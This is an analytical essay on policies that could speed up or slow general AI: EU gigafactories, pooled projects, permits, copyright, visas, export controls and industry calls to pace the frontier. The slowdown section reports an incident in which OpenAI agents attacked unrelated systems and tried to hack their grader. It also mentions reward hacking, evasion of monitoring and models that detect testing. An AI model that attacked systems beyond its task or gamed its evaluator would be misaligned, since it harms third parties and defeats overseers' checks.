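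The gigafactories would be much larger, but they depend mostly on private money. The Commission wants more than €30 billion in total, of which public funds can cover at most 35%. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reports that only about €1 billion was committed when bidding opened in July. According to Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*, 18 of the 27 national governments have pledged a total of about €3 billion.

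China has named general AI as a public goal more explicitly than any other country. In May 2023, Beijing's city government adopted measures to promote it, covering shared computing power, training data, research, practical uses and regulation. SCSP describes two institutes in the city as national programmes. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) does basic research and trains researchers, while the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) draws heavily on cognitive science and neuroscience. BIGAI may be the closest thing to the project Marcus wanted, though it is national rather than international. China's strongest models have come from companies such as DeepSeek, so the country's progress is weak evidence that a state institute would be faster.

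### How much time could pooling save?

If three companies with equal computing power merged their AI research, they could train a model with three times as much computing power as any of them could use alone. By the estimate Cunningham and colleagues use, this would produce a one-time gain of about seven points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about six months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year.

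The companies could also share their methods and stop repeating one another's experiments. In the best case, research effort would triple as well. If efficiency kept pace with effort, as it has so far, the merged group's methods might eventually become three times as efficient as they would otherwise be. That would add another seven points, for a total gain of about a year.

The true gain would probably be smaller. Rivals already learn from one another through published papers, released models and staff who change jobs. Companies also need many of their chips to serve customers, whose payments fund research. And if progress has roughly doubled in speed, as METR found at Anthropic, 14 points now represent closer to six months of progress than a year.

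Setting up the project would use up some or all of the time saved. Von der Leyen announced the gigafactories in February 2025, and bidding opened 17 months later. The Commission has since extended the deadline for some bids from 12 November to 30 December, and expects to choose the winners in early 2027, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. Operators would then have 18 months to start work, so the first sites might open in late 2028, more than three years after the announcement. An American project could use existing data centres, but it would still have to sign contracts and get money from Congress, and it might have to win in court.

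Pooling resources would most help groups that cannot afford an experiment on their own, such as a university team that wants to test a method in a very large training run. It would help OpenAI and Google much less, because they already run such tests.

### What one project might lose

A national project would need researchers who now work for companies. *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI*, a 2025 Washington Examiner column by the economist Sebastien Laye, describes a workshop with six professional forecasters and five AI policy experts. The participants doubted that the government could manage AI development directly, because the researchers are highly specialised and companies are far ahead. An American project might also struggle to recruit foreign researchers or the leading teams in London and Paris, particularly if the work were secret.

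Secrecy would slow researchers outside the project too. Bostrom notes that Vice President Harry Truman didn't know about the Manhattan Project until President Roosevelt died. A military AI project would probably publish even less than companies do now. A laboratory like CERN would share its results widely, so a government trying to beat its rivals might refuse to fund it.

Some delays would be deliberate. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board of technical experts that could block the training of a new model, along with formal safety checks before each stage of development. Such checks may be worth the time they take, but they would reduce a project's speed advantage.

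One project could also commit everyone to the same mistake. Today, if one company chooses a poor method, its rivals can overtake it. A project with a monopoly on computing power would have no rivals, and its managers might not realise that a better method existed. SCSP's parallel projects would reduce this risk but lose some of the benefit of pooling.

### Bombs, colliders and vaccines

The Manhattan Project had a clear target. By the time it began, physicists knew that splitting uranium atoms released energy, and they could estimate how much material a bomb would need. They didn't know the best way to produce the material, so they tried several methods at once and compared the results. They could test a bomb to find out whether they had succeeded.

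CERN's largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider, also had a clear specification. Its designers knew what energy it had to reach and which undiscovered particle, the Higgs boson, it might find. CERN approved it in 1994 and switched it on in 2008. If an AI project had been approved in 2012, when deep learning had its breakthrough, and had followed the same schedule, it would be switching on its machine this year.

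General AI is a much less exact target. The commission's definition requires a system to outdo the best human minds at every task, while more than a fifth of the researchers in the Cybernews poll think general AI already exists. If the government paid a company to build it, the two could easily disagree about whether the company had finished.

The comparison fits better now than in 2017, because developers have a method that improves with more computing power. If general AI needs only larger versions of current systems, building it is mostly engineering, and a government could set targets for chips, electricity and test scores. If, as Patel argues, it also needs a new way to learn from experience, nobody can yet specify what to build.

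Laye prefers the model of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that helped companies produce COVID-19 vaccines within a year. The government would set clear goals, fund a few ambitious projects and help with computing power and security. Laye is certain that this would produce an automated researcher able to make ten years of progress in one, and that it would take only a year, but he doesn't explain how he reached that figure.

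Warp Speed worked partly because the government ordered doses before anyone knew which vaccines would succeed, so companies could build factories early without risking all their own money. Leading AI companies already have investors and customers willing to pay for their next models, so advance orders would make more difference to a developer of unusual chips or methods that have no buyers yet.

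## Which changes in law and regulation could speed progress?

Changing a law costs a government much less than building a laboratory, but many of the laws now in dispute have little to do with research. Building permits and copyright rules affect how quickly developers can train more capable models, while rules about AI in hiring affect how employers use existing ones. Repealing a hiring rule might raise developers' revenue, some of which would eventually pay for research, but that is a slow and indirect way to speed research up.

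### Permits and power for data centres

Faster permits would ease the shortage of computing power, which is probably the main bottleneck. In 2025 the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, proposed "special compute zones" on federal land for clusters of at least five gigawatts, and exemptions from environmental review. *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, from rebuilding.tech, argues that concentrating on a few regions would reduce the number of parties who have to agree. It also recommends using the zones to improve security against foreign hackers, because a developer that spends heavily on security alone may fall behind its rivals.

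The US government has adopted parts of this agenda. The White House's July 2025 executive order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, covers data centres that need more than 100 megawatts and offers them federal land. Its other measures include new exemptions from environmental review and faster water permits, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order to Facilitate Data Center Development*. Data Center Frontier's *Build Fast, Pay Your Way* (2026) reports that, in return, the government now expects the largest companies to pay for the power and transmission lines they need.

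A full environmental impact statement traditionally takes 18 to 36 months, according to Data Center Frontier's *America's AI Action Plan*, about as long as building the data centre. But many projects never need one, because federal review applies only if a project needs a federal permit, uses federal land or gets substantial federal money, according to Compute Law Blog. The law firm Pillsbury notes that building on federal land may itself trigger a review. Some of the new exemptions may therefore only remove a delay that a private site would have avoided.

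If faster permits let every leading developer open its next data centre six months early, each would have roughly 1.5 times as much capacity at any given date as it would otherwise have had, because the largest data centres have been growing 2.3-fold a year. By the estimate Cunningham and colleagues use, that would add just under three points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or a little over two months of progress at 14 points a year. This rough calculation gives a one-time gain, and it assumes the extra chips would also be available six months early.

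It is too soon to see much effect from the 2025 order, because a large site approved that autumn would not open until late 2027. Federal permits are only one obstacle. Holland & Hart's *Permitting the AI Buildout* describes power supply as another and says water and local land use are becoming more important. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, while American electricity output has barely grown since 2008.

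The main objection is that residents may pay higher electricity bills or lose water. Environmental review is one of their few chances to object before construction starts. In 2026, state legislators introduced more than 300 data centre bills in over 30 states, according to LexBlog, many of them meant to stop households from paying for data centres' electricity. An executive order can't override a county's zoning decision, so a federal policy that angers residents could slow construction.

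### Copyright and training data

Developers train models on enormous amounts of text, much of it under copyright. A law that clearly allowed such training would protect their supply of data and reduce the risk of lawsuits. American developers rely on fair use, a rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. When deciding whether copying is fair, judges consider its purpose, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took and the effect on the market for the original.

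| Case | Stage | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Bartz v. Anthropic | Trial court, June 2025; later settled | Training on books was fair use, but keeping a library of pirated copies wasn't |
| Kadrey v. Meta | Trial court, June 2025 | Fair use on the evidence presented, though better evidence of market harm could change the result |
| Thomson Reuters v. ROSS | Appeals court, September 2026 | Copying legal summaries to build a rival search tool wasn't fair use |
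| In re OpenAI | Trial court, undecided | OpenAI has asked for a ruling that training is fair use |

The ROSS decision is the first federal appeals court ruling on fair use in AI training, but it leaves open whether training language models is fair use. The court distinguished ROSS's tool from language models because it found passages in judicial opinions and couldn't write anything new, according to National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training*. The court also counted the loss of a market for licensing training data against ROSS. That reasoning could become circular in later cases, since few developers will pay for licences if the law doesn't require them. The Justice Department has argued in the OpenAI case that training language models can be fair use, according to Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026). On 4 December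 another appeals court revived two media companies' claims against OpenAI, according to Weld's *2nd Circ. Reopens Publishers' Copyright Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

The European Union has a written copyright exception for text and data mining, but copyright owners can opt out. In November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the EU's highest court, gave his view in a case about Google's Gemini chatbot and a Hungarian publisher's articles. The *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) treats the questions about training as hypothetical because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on those articles. He still thinks the exception generally covers training, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Advocate General gives opinion on AI chatbots using online news articles*. But he thinks a chatbot's answers may infringe a publisher's rights if the chatbot gets around a paywall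 or repeats so much of an article's wording that nobody needs to read the original. His opinion would therefore make it easier to build models in Europe but harder to use them for news. The court usually follows its advisers but doesn't have to, as Landauro and Foo (2026) note in *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach*.

Japan is more permissive. Since 2019, Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act has allowed people to copy works for data analysis and other purposes that don't involve enjoying the works, unless this would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. The article has no general opt-out like the European one.

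Japan has a permissive copyright law, but the strongest models come from the United States, where the law is less settled. The comparison is crude, because the United States also has far more chips and investment, but it suggests that copyright law isn't the main bottleneck, that a permissive law isn't enough, and that legal uncertainty hasn't stopped developers.

A bad outcome in court could still slow AI developers down. Anthropic's settlement in the Bartz case cost $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). That is about 5% of the combined yearly sales rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. If a typical book contains 130,000 word fragments, all 300 trillion fragments of high-quality text would cost about $7 trillion at the same rate. Licences for web pages would surely be much cheaper, and the settlement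 was about piracy, but no developer could afford anything close to that price. A clear copyright exception would therefore mainly prevent a slowdown, since it wouldn't create new text and developers already use much of what exists.

Authors and publishers object that developers would profit from their work without paying for it. Unpaid use could eventually hurt AI progress too, because if chatbots draw paying readers away from news outlets, there will be less new journalism to train on.

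### Visas for researchers

Looser migration rules could bring researchers to the laboratories with the most chips, but the United States has tightened its rules. The H-1B visa lets employers hire skilled foreigners, and most employers share an annual limit of 85,000 visas. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for workers outside the country.

A federal judge struck down the $100,000 H-1B fee in June 2026, ruling that it was a tax Congress had never approved, according to Financial Express' *Can Trump reinstate the $100,000 H-1B fee?*. An appeals court refused to revive it in July, but Trump extended it for another year anyway in September. Hindustan Times' *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee for another year despite ongoing legal battle* reports that the government can't collect the fee during its appeal. However, Mondaq's *Presidential Proclamation Extends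 $100K H-1B Fee* predicts that officials will argue the ruling doesn't cover the extension. The administration has also proposed a separate fee of $103,265 for foreign graduates already in the United States.

The fee discouraged applications. Only about 85 employers had paid it by February 2026, and the September proclamation cited just over 700 petitions that included the payment, according to Caldwell (2026), in *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B visa fee requirement for another year*. The White House reports that registrations by the largest outsourcing firms fell by 92%. These figures don't show how many AI researchers stayed away. Leading companies could easily pay $100,000, given what some already offer top researchers, so the fee is a bigger problem for universities and start-ups. The visa lottery also now favours jobs with higher pay, which may help AI companies.

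Rules for students may matter more in the long run, because many researchers first come to the United States to study. In July 2026 the government published a rule that would have required most foreign students to apply for an extension to stay longer than four years, and many doctorates take longer than that. A judge struck the rule down on 16 November, according to National Law Review's *Court Vacates DHS Rule Setting Fixed Admission Periods*.

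Even a generous visa policy would probably speed up AI only modestly, since 10% more researchers would raise a company's research output by about 3%. The worldwide gain would be smaller, because a researcher who moves from Toronto to San Francisco leaves a job in Toronto. Supporters of the visa fee argue that employers use foreign workers to hold down Americans' pay. That is more plausible for routine programming than for the few people who can design a leading model.

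### Overriding state AI laws

In the United States, companies must follow AI laws in every state where they do business. They would prefer pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law, because one set of rules would be cheaper to follow. Congress hasn't passed such a law. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, the president signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes these and later attempts, and quotes EPIC's argument that the president has no power to override state laws.

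The industry's main estimate comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, which calculated that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption, based on the group's own assumptions. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show that pre-emption would lead anyone to build a more capable model sooner.

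Some state bills do apply to developers of the largest models. A Utah bill would have required them to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and placed the heaviest duties on companies that earn at least $500 million a year. It failed in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Writing a safety plan costs very little compared with training a leading model, so blocking this bill probably saved developers almost no time.

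The leading federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, may no longer give the industry what it wants, because Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, now proposes letting stricter state laws stand. Supporters of state laws say that states can respond to new problems faster than Congress. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, objects even to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI", as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

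### Europe's delays and missing standards

The European AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. These duties were to start in August 2026. An amendment adopted in June moved the date to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices and toys, according to *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* (Pala, 2026).

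The amendment didn't postpone the duties on developers of general-purpose models (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). A company that trains a large model in Paris has the same obligations as before, while a bank that wants to use the model to assess loans gets another 16 months to comply. The delay may help European firms adopt AI, but it does almost nothing for research. Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act regulates too much, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026).

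The delay happened partly because companies didn't know how to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated this October, explains that the Commission asked for technical standards by April 2025, but the standards bodies missed that deadline and a later one. They published the first standard only in October 2026. A system that meets such a standard counts as complying with the corresponding part of the law unless someone shows otherwise.

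This supports the argument that clear rules can speed up adoption and investment. If there is no standard for AI systems that read X-rays, a hospital's lawyers have to guess what the law requires, and a cautious hospital may wait. Once a standard exists, the hospital can ask the supplier for proof of compliance and sign the contract. Investors can also estimate the cost of a known rule more easily than the cost of one that may change. By this argument, the delay could even slow adoption if buyers wait until 2027 to see the final requirements. But clarity is a poor reason to keep a badly designed rule, because a clear rule can still be expensive.

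### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a product on real users for a limited time while a regulator supervises. The company learns what the law requires before it invests in a full launch, and the regulator learns how the product works. The AI Act requires every EU country to have access to at least one sandbox by August 2027, a deadline that the recent amendment moved back from August 2026. The amendment also makes access easier for firms with up to 750 employees, according to The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*.

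The best evidence comes from finance. In 2020, economists at the Bank for International Settlements studied the sandbox that Britain's financial regulator opened in 2016. Firms that entered it later raised about 15% more capital than similar firms that hadn't yet entered. The regulator chose which firms to admit, so some of the difference may reflect the firms' quality, although comparing early entrants with later ones reduces this problem.

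An AI sandbox might help a start-up sell a medical chatbot in the same way, but a developer doesn't need one to train a model in its own data centre. Sandboxes can also harm the public, since regulators may become too friendly with the firms they supervise, and a test that goes wrong could hurt the first users.

### Export controls on chips

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Relaxing the controls would probably speed up Chinese AI, but if chips are scarce, it could leave fewer for American developers and slow their progress. In the short run, the controls mainly affect who gets the chips and have little effect on how many the world produces.

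The rules have changed repeatedly. In December 2025 the government agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 it had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). That is enough for eight European gigafactories of 100,000 chips each. None of the chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since stopped H200 shipments to China. On 16 November the government also moved to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in foreign data centres. Members of both parties want stricter controls in this year's defence bill.

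The controls' effect on Chinese AI is hard to measure, because nobody knows how many chips smugglers have supplied or how many China would have bought without the controls. The Foundation for American Innovation argued in 2025 that the controls had limited China's computing capacity but had failed to keep it from building advanced AI. Both claims may be right, but the foundation didn't test them. By the estimate Cunningham and colleagues use, a developer with half as much training compute would score about 4.5 points lower on the Epoch index, or about four months of progress. With a tenth as much, it would score about 15 points lower, or about 13 months of progress. Better methods could make up some of the difference.

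The controls may also encourage China to build its own chip industry. If it succeeds, the world could eventually have more AI chips than it would without the controls. American chipmakers lose sales that would have helped pay for their next designs. Defenders reply that the controls are meant to limit China's military power and to slow AI progress there.

### Competition and open models

Competition law can prevent a merger that would leave one company in control of the best models or most of the chips. That keeps several methods under development, but strict enforcement may also prevent companies from pooling their computing power. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

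Regulators may also have to decide how much control a company can have over other people's data. Publishers depend on Google for readers, and the European Publishers Council says they shouldn't have to choose between appearing in Google's search results and protecting their work from its AI. If regulators agreed, Google could lose some of the articles Gemini uses in its answers, and its rivals would compete for those articles on more equal terms. This would mainly affect chatbots' answers about the news.

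Open models, which anyone can download, spread ideas more directly. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model and described how it had trained the model, so researchers elsewhere could study the method and build on it. The AI Act encourages such releases by exempting all but the most powerful open models from some paperwork. The Foundation for American Innovation wants the government to check American open models for hidden flaws, partly so that foreign customers will trust them.

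The effect of openness on the pace of the most advanced work is less certain. Leading American companies keep their best models closed and use the income from them to fund the next ones. A law that forced them to publish everything would help universities at first but could reduce investment later. A developer also can't recall an open model if criminals misuse it.

### Which changes would help most?

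The ranking below gives most weight to whether a change would ease a bottleneck in research, and then to how good the evidence is.

| Rank | Change | Bottleneck it eases | Building or use | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Faster permits and power connections | Computing power and electricity | Building | Fair: review and construction times are known, but results will take years |
| 2 | Looser chip export controls | Computing power in China | Both | Fair for China, poor for the world as a whole |
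| 3 | Clear permission to train on copyrighted work | Data | Building | Mixed: lawsuits are costly, but permissive Japan doesn't lead |
| 4 | Easier visas for researchers | Research staff | Building | Weak: visa counts don't separate out AI researchers |
| 5 | Competition policy and open models | Ideas | Both | Weak: plausible effects in both directions |
| 6 | Regulatory sandboxes | Little effect on research | Use | Good for start-up funding in finance, indirect for AI |
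| 7 | Delays to the AI Act's high-risk duties | Little effect on research | Use | Weak: the delay has only just begun |
| 8 | Overriding state AI laws | Little effect on research | Mostly use | Weak: an industry estimate of adoption |

A government that wanted AI to spread through the economy would need to rank these policies differently, with regulatory sandboxes and clear technical standards near the top and export controls near the bottom. Even for research, visas might come to matter more than permits if people who can choose good questions became scarcer than chips.

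## Should governments speed up general AI at all?

Faster permits, larger grants and easier visas are good policies only if faster progress toward general AI is desirable. In September 2026 the heads of the leading American AI companies backed a slower pace, but President Trump ruled it out.

### The case for going faster

People can die because a technology arrives late. IFP cites global health grantmaker Jacob Trefethen's list of medical technologies, including malaria vaccines and tuberculosis vaccines for adults. Together they would save about 3.6 million lives a year. All of them are achievable, but they probably won't be available within five years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

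If general AI would raise American growth from 2% to 5% a year, a one-year delay would also leave the economy about 3% smaller in every later year than it would otherwise have been. At the economy's current size, that is a loss of roughly $900 billion a year.

Even with the best models, however, new drugs would still need clinical trials, and IFP complains that regulators can hold them up for years. According to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*, existing AI could support years of innovation and growth even if development of more capable models stopped today. Improving health is therefore a better reason to remove specific obstacles to medical research than to get general AI a few months sooner.

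For many politicians, rivalry with China is the more urgent argument. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* quotes Trump telling reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins". Amodei also thinks a Chinese lead would be dangerous, but he draws a different conclusion about speed.

### The case for going slower

AI may become more capable faster than people learn to align it, or make it pursue the goals they intend. Amodei says he changed his mind about the pace because AI has begun to speed up its own development and because of an incident in July 2026. In that incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program that graded them.

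Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was small. Amodei worries that in six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. Milder incidents have already happened at other companies, including his own.

Security is also behind. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. IFP estimates that technical research on misuse and misalignment makes up about 2% of AI papers and receives roughly $100 million a year, an amount that the four largest technology companies spend on buildings and equipment in little more than an hour.

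Competition discourages caution, because a company that stops to fix a problem may lose customers to one that doesn't. In a filing before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" (quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*).

Some researchers think the danger is very close. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who sees a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. The magazine calls his view an outlier. Even the people who worry most about such risks usually think they are a few years away, and many other experts dispute the premises.

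A rough calculation shows why someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely might still want to slow down. Suppose a year's delay leads to 3.6 million deaths that AI would have prevented, and a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people. The delay would save lives on average if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.045 percentage points. Even if AI could prevent every death, about 60 million a year, the threshold would be only 0.75 percentage points.

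But the calculation assumes that delay reduces the risk. Delay could increase the risk if a less careful developer took the lead, or make no difference if companies wasted the time. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. He believes an extra year or two now could greatly reduce those dangers.

### What researchers prefer

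In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked respondents which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them "feel most optimistic for humanity's future", and told them to "assume any change in speed affects all projects equally". About 38% chose a faster rate (22.8% "somewhat faster" and 15.6% "much faster"), 35% chose a slower one (29.9% "somewhat slower" and 4.8% "much slower"), and the other 27% chose "current speed".

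The Cybernews survey of October 2026 asked researchers how quickly the most advanced AI systems should be developed. According to Playtech's Romanian report, 39.2% say that developers should slow down, 15.7% support a temporary halt and 25.5% would keep the current pace. The report doesn't include the remaining fifth's answers. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half favoured "slowing or stopping frontier AI development". The survey had only about 100 respondents, which gives a margin of error of around ten percentage points, so there may not be a majority for slowing or stopping among researchers as a whole.

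The two surveys can't establish whether opinion has moved toward caution since 2023, because they asked different people different questions, and only AI Impacts told respondents to assume that rivals would slow down too. Progress has also sped up, so someone who wanted it "somewhat faster" in 2023 could want it slower now without having changed their mind about the ideal speed.

Almost half of the Cybernews respondents expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, and 29% expected it to be bad. But 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years.

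### The companies ask for a slower pace

In 2023, Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and others called for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Amodei and Altman didn't sign. In July 2026, Amodei signed a letter from AI company employees about the ability to "pace the frontier", and Anthropic endorsed it, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

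Amodei went further in his September essay. He wants outside evaluators to have almost the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, and governments to seek an agreement with China. He would let training continue, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up. According to *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* in The Indian Express, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the general idea. OpenAI had already paused training of GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks.

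On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for a federal law, including mandatory testing, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if safety work hasn't progressed enough by January.

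The delay may have only a tiny effect on AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that it will push back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the postponed run can use any new discoveries.

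Waiting periods could achieve more. For 14 days after training a new leading model, Anthropic won't use it to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Lifland's estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that the length of the wait matters a great deal:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
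|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic is the only source for both the original and new training dates. The company had already mentioned a delay in its October share filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that companies haven't given evaluators all the access they promised. He also says Amodei never explains why he believes Anthropic can build such powerful AI safely.

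### OpenAI's limit and Anthropic's objections

UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. Pachocki had already suggested basing such limits on perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) and other measurements. Companies would agree not to cross a limit until they reached a stated safety milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

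In OpenAI's post, Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the logarithm of perplexity falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, from 0.76 for the model behind the first mathematical breakthroughs. At the rate of improvement METR calculated for 2026, that drop would take five or six months. A limit in that range could affect companies very soon, but Pachocki doesn't propose an exact number.

Kaplan also wants shared measures but objects to relying on perplexity. Perplexity doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, so the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the stronger o3. The limit would also encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning. If the rewards are badly designed, this can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing what people want.

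Larger pretrained models may be better behaved. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's automated misalignment score fell from 3.19 for its small Haiku 5.5 model to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that models are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested, which makes the scores harder to interpret.

Kaplan prefers to combine benchmarks taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, outside auditors and waiting periods. His objections are strong against a limit based on perplexity alone, but Pachocki didn't propose one. OpenAI also admits that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining and is hard to compare between companies. Nathan Lambert is more sceptical and argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier.

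### Would China take the lead?

China and the United States both rejected Amodei's September proposal. TechRadar reports that the Chinese government called it "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". The state-run Global Times described it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The complaint has some basis, since Amodei wants to keep export controls on chips while asking China to cooperate on safety.

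Trump objected that a slowdown would let China catch up quickly. He said the United States was "leading China on AI" and that he wanted to keep it that way, according to TechRadar. His administration has accepted some milder measures. A White House accord supports embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, and the United States has taken steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

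A slowdown might shrink the United States' lead less than Trump fears. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models are six or seven months behind. IFP calculates that the leading American companies' 16-fold advantage in computing power should put them about 13 months ahead. Chinese developers close about half of that gap through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. If American companies progressed more slowly or released their models later, Chinese companies would have less to copy.

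The 13-month figure is plausible. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that 16 times the computing power adds about 18 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or 15 to 16 months of progress at the recent rate.

China's benefit from distillation is less certain, because evidence is scarce. Anthropic says new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If that lasts, China will already be losing much of this help, so delaying American releases would slow its progress less.

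Even a 13-month lead would allow only a limited slowdown. That may be enough if Amodei is right that a year or two would greatly reduce the danger. Lifland thinks the world needs many years, so he wants an immediate pause in AI research and development, followed by negotiations with China. His group's "Plan A" would have both countries pause for a couple of years and check each other's compliance. Semafor compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set politics aside.

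### Speeding up defences first

A government can also try to change the order in which technologies arrive. IFP supports speeding up useful technologies that companies neglect (selective acceleration) and protection against new dangers (defensive acceleration). Its examples are the Human Genome Project, which put basic genetic data in the public domain, and Operation Warp Speed.

IFP thinks the best approach depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. In cybersecurity, an AI that finds flaws can help defenders fix them, so faster defence may be enough. In biology, a dangerous virus could spread before people could make and distribute a vaccine, so IFP also wants to restrict some tools and have companies that make DNA to order check what their customers are buying.

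The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* calls for more research on predicting how AI models will behave, protecting the hardware they run on and managing large numbers of agents. DARPA and the National Science Foundation would lead a consortium in which companies provide access to models and universities provide researchers. A fellowship that also awards fast grants would cost about $40 million a year.

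Agencies could begin by moving 5% to 10% of their existing AI research money into this work. Based on the $2.8 billion federal request for 2026, that would be $140 million to $280 million, more than IFP's estimate for the whole field of safety research. The Federation expects companies to fix faults that annoy customers but to neglect costly basic research and failures involving many companies' agents, where liability is unclear.

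Both proposals work best if defences can advance without making general AI more capable, which is realistic for some kinds of work but not others.

| Work | Protection it offers | Likely boost to general AI |
|---|---|---|
| DNA screening and faster vaccine production | Makes engineered viruses harder to obtain or spread | Almost none |
| Secure chips and data centres | Makes models harder to steal | Small, and rivals may progress more slowly |
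| Research on how models learn and behave | Helps reveal dangerous abilities | Uncertain, since developers can use it to plan training |
| AI that finds and repairs software flaws | Closes gaps before attackers use them | Large, because it needs better coding agents |
| Automatic verification of programs and proofs | Shows that software meets its specification | Large, because it can also mark a model's attempts during training |

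Safety research can be hard to separate from work that speeds up AI. Researchers developed training from human feedback partly to make AI follow human wishes, and it became a standard step in making chatbots useful enough to sell. Better assurance could also speed up AI if it increases adoption, as the Federation hopes, and companies spend the extra revenue on chips. Anthropic's 14-day rule has a similar difficulty because it exempts safety and security research and lets the company decide what counts.

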